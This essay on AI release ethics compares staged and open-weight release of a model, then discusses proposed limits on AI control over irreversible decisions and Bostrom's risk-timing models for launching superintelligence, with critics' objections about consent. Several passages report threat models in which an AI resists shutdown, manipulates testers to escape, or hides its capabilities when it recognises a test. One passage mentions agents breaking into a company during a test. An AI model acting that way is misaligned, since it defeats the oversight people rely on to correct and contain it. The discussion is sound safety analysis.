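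The Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. The company then offered hosted access more widely and published the weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. The table compares hosted access like this with the period after the weights are published.

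| Van de Poel's condition | While access is hosted and limited | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the effects | Mostly possible, though some misuse goes unnoticed | Only indirectly, for example by checking altered versions that people post |
| Contain the risks | Partly | Very little |
| Scale up gradually | Yes | No, anyone can download it |
| Be able to stop | Yes, for future use | No, except by users who choose to stop |
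| Avoid lock-in | Users may depend on one company | Users can keep a copy, but many products may share its flaws |
| Democratic approval | Only if a public body gives it | Only if a public body gives it |
| Let people withdraw | Users can, but others affected often cannot | The same |
| Reverse or compensate harm | Sometimes | Harder, because it may be unclear who caused it |

Starting with a few users is like treating participants one at a time in a first-in-human trial. It protects people only if the developer learns from the early users and is willing to stop. Z.AI gave up most of its remaining control in the last stage of its release, so the value of the earlier stages depends on what it could learn from the tests before then.

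Neither kind of release meets the condition on democratic approval by itself. A company that chooses its own testers and decides when they have finished is being careful, but it has not asked anyone's permission. A national parliament could review the release, but people in almost any country can download the weights, and no parliament can approve a risk on behalf of people in other countries. The right to withdraw also mostly belongs to users. Someone can stop using a model, but she cannot stop a fraudster from using it to imitate her daughter's voice.

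Van de Poel treats his 16 conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override. If they were strict requirements, developers could never publish weights, even those of a small translation model that could hardly hurt anyone. He also asks for the harm to be reversible, rather than the release itself. The translation model would do well on that condition, because there would be little harm to reverse. Another condition, that an experiment should not undermine society's resilience, may even favour open weights, because hospitals and banks can run open-weight models on their own computers to look for weaknesses before attackers find them.

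### What open release gives and what waiting costs

The benefits of publishing weights can last as long as the dangers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few universities could study one in detail if developers kept all weights private. With the weights, researchers can examine how a model works, speakers of a minority language can adapt it, and doctors can use it without sending patients' records to another company. These uses can continue even if the developer later raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Pugh's point that a good effect is better when it is permanent applies here too.

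The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Several proposals therefore treat models differently according to their risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would base the decision to publish weights on demonstrated safety and context, while *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep only the most capable tier closed.

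Waiting to publish a model that might be dangerous has option value, because a developer can publish a hosted model later but cannot withdraw a published one. Suppose publishing a model is worth +10 to society if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous. A few months of hosted testing would reduce the benefit of a safe model from 10 to 9 and catch four out of five dangerous models, which the developer would then not publish. If $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, publishing now is worth $10(1-p) - 200p$, and testing first is worth $9(1-p) - 40p$.

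| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −11.0 | +4.1 |
| 1% | +7.9 | +8.5 |
| 0.1% | +9.8 | +9.0 |

On these invented figures, the developer should test first if the chance of danger is above about 0.6%. Below that, the delay would do more harm than the tests would be expected to prevent. A rule requiring the same long wait for every model would therefore do harm when applied to the safest ones.

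The tests must also be able to find the danger. Testers who only ask the hosted model questions may learn how well its safeguards work but nothing about what it can do without them. Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate tampering before release by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks themselves. Testing that caught no dangerous models would only postpone the benefits, so it would be worth less than publishing immediately at any value of $p$ below 1.

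Waiting is also worth less if someone else is about to publish a similar model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a developer that withholds its weights may delay the danger by only a few months. This is why many people judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. But if ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase in risk may be large even though each added little. Preventing that would require the developers to agree on a limit, or a government to set one.

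### Keeping irreversible decisions out of AI's hands

Shu and Wei argue that nobody can prove that an advanced AI system will always be right, so safety should mean controlling irreversibility. On this view, people can tolerate many errors as long as no single system can cause irreversible harm by itself. They propose three boundaries:

- AI systems should have no authority to take decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using weapons or shutting down a power grid.
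- They should not directly control critical resources, such as large computing clusters or bank accounts.
- They should not increase their own abilities or permissions faster than a fixed rate unless outsiders approve.

A low error rate is not enough because AI systems can act so often. If each of $N$ independent actions has a probability $p$ of causing an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss is

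$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If each action has a one-in-a-million risk of causing harm, an AI system that takes a million actions has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. A surgeon with the same error rate would almost certainly retire without causing any.

Shu and Wei measure a system's control by multiplying four things: how often it makes decisions, how much each one matters, how widely they take effect, and what share of them outsiders cannot reverse. They offer a theorem that if all three boundaries hold, every AI system will have less control than the most powerful human institution. This follows quite closely from the assumptions, which already reserve the most important decisions and resources for people. The third boundary also seems too weak for the theorem, because limiting how fast a system's abilities grow does not limit how large they eventually become. A system that adds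 a tenth of its original abilities each year will have doubled them in ten years. Outsiders would also need to be able to stop the growth altogether.

The paper is theoretical, and Shu and Wei say that researchers still need to test and calibrate its claims in particular industries. Its practical advice is sensible but hard to follow because someone must decide in advance which actions are irreversible. Few people would have thought to list reposting public information, although posting something online can easily be permanent. Shu and Wei also warn that human approval may become a formality if people have too little time or information to do anything but agree with the system.

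The boundaries do not help with the decision to publish weights, because people already make that decision and can make it badly. The developer also cannot enforce the boundaries after publication, since anyone who downloads the model can connect their copy to a bank account and let it act without asking permission.

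## Launching superintelligence as risky surgery

Once people have copied a dangerous model, its developer cannot take it back, but people can still try to defend themselves against it. They might not get that chance against a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers think that launching one could kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) accepts this danger but argues that people alive today may still have good reason to take the risk. He compares launching superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

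### The heart patient

Bostrom imagines a patient with advanced heart disease who expects to live for several more months. Her risk of dying on any one day is small, but it accumulates. Bypass surgery has a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, she will live for many more years in better health. Whether she should have it, and when, depends on how she feels about risk, how much the surgery would improve her life, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon become available.

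In the analogy, the disease is ageing and every other cause of death, which together kill about 170,000 people a day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Bostrom disagrees with writers who compare building one to Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas people who never build superintelligence will still die. Refusing to build it can also be irreversible, as refusing surgery can be for a patient whose disease is getting worse.

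His first model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

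$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which means when $x$ is below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom also lets the quality of life change. If those 60 years were twice as good as life is now, the threshold would rise to 67%.

In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable, since the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any lower risk. At a risk of 96%, for example, life expectancy would be 56 years only because everyone would have a 4% chance of living for another 1,400 years and a 96% chance of dying immediately.

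Bostrom acknowledges that few people would flip a coin that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. His later models therefore give each extra year less weight the more years a person already has. His middle setting for this weighting lowers the simple model's threshold only from 97% to about 93%. That setting still seems to assume too much tolerance for risk, because it implies that people would accept as much as a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining lives.

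### Who the model leaves out

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. The impersonal perspective, which he leaves for later work, also counts everyone who might live in the future. His result depends largely on this restriction. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that $10^{16}$ people could yet live on Earth. Suppose each of them would live for 70 years, whether or not anyone built superintelligence, as long as humanity survived. If their years counted as much as ours, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 0.0016%, or one in 64,000.

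That calculation assumes humanity is otherwise safe. Bostrom expects the danger from other technologies to grow and thinks a superintelligence could reduce it. Someone who cares about future people might therefore still want to launch one eventually, but would usually have much more reason to wait until it was safe.

### Failures that people could undo

In Bostrom's simple model, failure means that everyone dies, so nobody can reverse it. But a launch could also fail in a way that people recovered from, for instance if a system did great damage before its developers shut it down. The model has no term for such failures. The following extension, which is not in his paper, adds only one number to the model to account for them.

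Let $L_0$ be life expectancy without superintelligence and $L_1$ life expectancy with it. Let $x$ now be the chance of any failure, and let $r$ be the share of failures that people can undo. If they undo a failure, they go back to having $L_0$ years. If they can't, everyone dies. Launching then raises life expectancy when

$$(1 - x)L_1 + x\,r\,L_0 > L_0,$$

which rearranges to

$$x < \frac{L_1 - L_0}{L_1 - r\,L_0}.$$

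The table shows this threshold when $L_0$ is 40 years.

| Share of failures that people can undo | Threshold if success gives 1,400 years | Threshold if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 33% |
| Half | 98.6% | 50% |
| Nine in ten | 99.7% | 83% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Undoing a failed launch gives people back the 40 years they had staked, which matters much more when the possible gain is small. Suppose the chance of failure is 20% and people can undo half of the failures. They then recover 40 years in one case out of ten, which adds 4 years to life expectancy. If success gives 1,400 years, life expectancy rises from 1,120 years to 1,124, which hardly affects the decision. If success gives 60 years, only 20 more than not launching, life expectancy rises from 48 years to 52, and the gain over not launching grows from 8 years to 12.

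The difference also looks larger in percentages than in odds, because a threshold that starts at 97% has very little room to rise. Being able to undo half of the failures doubles the odds of failure people could accept in both cases. With the larger prize, they could accept 68 failures for every success instead of 34. With the smaller one, they could accept one failure for every success instead of one for every two successes.

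It would be a mistake to conclude that reversibility is unimportant if superintelligence could give people 1,400 years. The threshold shows whether launching is better than never launching, but not how much better a reversible launch is than an irreversible one. People who undo a failure can also try again. If every attempt carries the same 20% chance of failure and they can undo half of the failures, life expectancy is

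$$\frac{(1 - x)L_1}{1 - x\,r} = \frac{0.8 \times 1400}{1 - 0.1} \approx 1244 \text{ years},$$

ignoring the time between attempts. The ability to undo failures is now worth 124 years to each person instead of 4, and it would be worth more if developers learned from the first failure. This is the same option value that a patient gains from a treatment she can stop. The threshold stays where it was, because at the threshold another attempt is worth no more than the 40 years people already have.

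Nobody knows how large $r$ would be. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, would not necessarily kill everyone. But the survivors might live for centuries under a system they could not switch off. Häggström argues that a very capable AI is likely to resist being shut down, because it will probably achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and acquires resources. A doctor who switches off a brain stimulator has to consider the patient's reaction, but does not face resistance from the device itself.

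### How long to wait

The heart patient can put off surgery in the hope of a safer operation, although she may die first. Bostrom's second model applies this to superintelligence. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying of other causes. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and $k$ the rate at which research reduces the risk. Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to

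$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}.$$

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, $k$ is about 0.105 and $p^*$ is 18.6%. At that level of risk, another year of research would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived to benefit from a successful launch, so waiting would lose about as much as it gained.

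If the risk today is $p_0$, and is higher than $p^*$, the best wait is

$$t = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_0}{p^*}.$$

The table applies this formula to different starting risks and rates of progress.

| Risk of launching today | Research removes 1% of risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
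| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk very quickly, and nearly useless if it does so very slowly. The strangest result in the table is that when research barely helps, launching today is optimal under the formula despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

Suppose the starting risk is 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 9.4 years raises this to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die in the meantime. Waiting until the risk was only 1% would take 37 years. By then about 60% of the people now alive would have died, and life expectancy, counted from today, would be about 572 years. So on this model, people now alive would do better to accept a 50% risk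 immediately than to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that success would give people 1,400 years. If it gave them 60, the best wait would be 19.5 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to 6.4%. Bostrom also finds that if people care 3% less about each successive year, the wait in the 1,400-year example grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good as before, the wait falls to 6.7 years.

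People could also wait longer if ordinary medicine kept them alive. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with no more risk of dying than they now face in less than ten. Similarly, a permanent treatment is much less attractive to a patient who already has a drug that works.

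### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into stages. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker ones and guess how far their results will apply to it. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, run it under restrictions and use it to help with safety research. He therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

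If so, the best time to pause is after the system exists but before its developers fully deploy it. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, people should even develop the system faster to reach this stage sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

During the pause, developers should decide when to launch based on test results, instead of fixing a date. In one model of testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe also has a 20% chance of failing each test. Such tests would soon reveal an 80% risk, but they often couldn't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

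A patient can study a one-time treatment for as long as she likes before having it, because it does nothing to her until then. A superintelligence, however, might have large effects during a pause before launch. Häggström points out that developers have to run a model to test it, which exposes the testers to it. If the model is good enough at manipulating people, it could use them to escape, and a model that recognises a test could hide what it can do. The irreversible step might then be the first test, before anyone had decided to launch. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face during a test, and they were much less capable than a superintelligence would be.

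Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire. Developers might move their work to secret or military projects, or computer hardware might keep improving and make later advances dangerously sudden. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He sees fewer such dangers if the leading developer voluntarily uses its lead to pause, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought the leader was only a few months ahead, which may be too short for the pauses that come out best in his models. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

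### What the patient wants

In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that the models count years of good life and leave out most other things people want. For example, they give no weight to many people's concern for future generations. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he suspects that most would think the question was mad.

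Other critics made similar points in online discussion of the paper. They said people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. One complained that in Bostrom's version of the surgery, a planner decides whether and when to operate, and the patient's preferences play no part.

Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the trade-offs to help her make it. He agreed that people have the other preferences, but said some of them point the opposite way, since people also want their parents to live. He said he regards the person-affecting perspective as only one part of a more complicated view of ethics, and wanted to work out what it implies.

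This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the surgery analogy makes it look more like advice to a patient than it is. A surgeon can ask a patient what she cares about and adjust the advice. The models use one set of values for eight billion people, and even people who share those values may disagree about how much risk to accept. Häggström mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development. Someone else might accept 10% or refuse one in a million.

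People who decide for others can also misjudge them. In a study Bostrom cites, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have decided on their behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to lose time. Bostrom uses the study as evidence that old people still value more life, and it is equally good evidence for asking patients directly.

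Another critic compared two launches. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The second is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and gives the remaining 3% another 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy is the same in both, so they are equally good under the simple model, but most people would call the second mass murder. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes were equally good. He seems right, but one of the most obvious reasons is that the victims never agreed to die for the survivors' benefit, and nobody has agreed to the first launch either.

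### Consent on behalf of everyone

Häggström offers a different analogy. A taxi driver sees a bridge starting to open and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, but the driver does ask. Häggström says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the people his company's models might endanger.

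The taxi analogy understates the benefits, since curing disease is worth far more than saving five minutes. But it represents the problem of consent better than the surgery analogy does, because the driver would risk other people's lives as well as his own. If a few executives or officials launched a superintelligence, they would be deciding for billions of people.

Those people would also lack most of the protections that a patient or trial participant has. A patient can change her mind about surgery until the anaesthetic takes effect, but nobody could opt out of a launch that others had decided on. A heart surgeon can say how many earlier patients died during surgery. A first-in-human trial has no earlier patients, but researchers can treat one person and wait before treating the next. A launch would in effect give everyone the first dose at the same time. Developers would have evidence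 only from weaker systems and restricted tests, which may mislead them as the monkey studies misled the researchers who tested TGN1412.

A patient also consents to one operation at a time. Häggström notes that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, developers may think it acceptable for the next. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Even if everyone had agreed to the first release, they would not have agreed to the combined risk of all 35.

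The launch would also affect people not yet born. If it succeeds, they will live in a world it shaped, and if it kills everyone, they will never exist. They can't consent to either outcome. Parents can decide for a child because they know her and usually put her interests first, but nobody has that relationship to all future generations.

Even among the living, one person's consent is a poor guide to another's interests. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. Suppose success would give everyone 20 more years. An 85-year-old with five years left would gain on average as long as the chance of universal death was below 80%. A 20-year-old with sixty years left would gain only if it was below 25%. At a risk of 50%, the 85-year-old would gain on average and the 20-year-old would lose, but any launch would affect them both.

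### Unanimity or a majority

If one of two adult conjoined twins needed surgery that could kill them both, surgeons would need both to agree. Giving everyone the same veto over launching superintelligence would amount to a ban, because somebody among eight billion people will always refuse. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die each year under that ban, and many of them might gladly have taken the risk.

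Doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment even if she will die without it. That rule is easier to defend than letting one person veto superintelligence, because the patient gives up only her own chance to live, while the person with the veto would also give up everyone else's. Still, people who wait can launch later, but nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. That difference matters less to someone who will die during the wait.

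Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would amount to prohibition, and says it would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work he cites, thinks anything less than a veto should not count as informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not fit projects that affect all of society. He calls instead for democratically legitimate collective consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well.

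In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström still thinks that requiring everyone's consent is too much, but considers the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable condition. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and calls this omission elitist. Bostrom had said in the earlier online discussion that people can analyse the consequences of a launch without settling who ought to decide on it. He added that the actual decision process will probably not be the most legitimate one, so the practical question is how to influence it.

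That may be an accurate prediction, but it does not justify the process. A doctor who expected a hospital to operate without asking the patient could still say it should ask. Bostrom's analysis might even help people decide, provided they saw its assumptions as well as its conclusion.

If a 60% majority of the world approved the launch, about 3.2 billion people would still face the risk against their will. A patient's relatives cannot consent to surgery for her by majority vote. Similarly, a global vote would make the launch more legitimate but would not give the outvoted the protection that consent gives a patient. This is why van de Poel wanted safeguards for minorities as well as democratic approval. The only safeguard that seems able to protect the outvoted from a launch that killed everyone is a requirement that the risk be very small before anyone votes.

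### The Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, includes a requirement of this kind. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatories.

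The two conditions resemble the two approvals that a medical trial needs. Scientists would judge whether the risk was acceptable, as an ethics committee does, and the public would then decide whether to take it. Neither approval would be enough alone. However, the statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed, or how to measure agreement.

Signatories disagree about whether this is a ban. One described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's description fits the first condition well, but the second would keep the prohibition in place if the public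 still did not want the technology, even after scientists agreed that it was safe.

Hardin also reports a US poll by the institute in which 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because someone can want more regulation and still want her country to develop superintelligence first. It also didn't measure the views of the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States.

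In Bostrom's model, the number of people who would die waiting for the statement's first condition to be met depends on how fast safety research progresses. Suppose scientists would agree that a launch was safe only when its risk had fallen from 50% to 1%, which is still far more than most people would accept for a routine operation. If research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, this would take 37 years, and most people alive today would die before the launch. If research halved the risk each year, it would take less than six years, and about 13% of people alive today would die before then.
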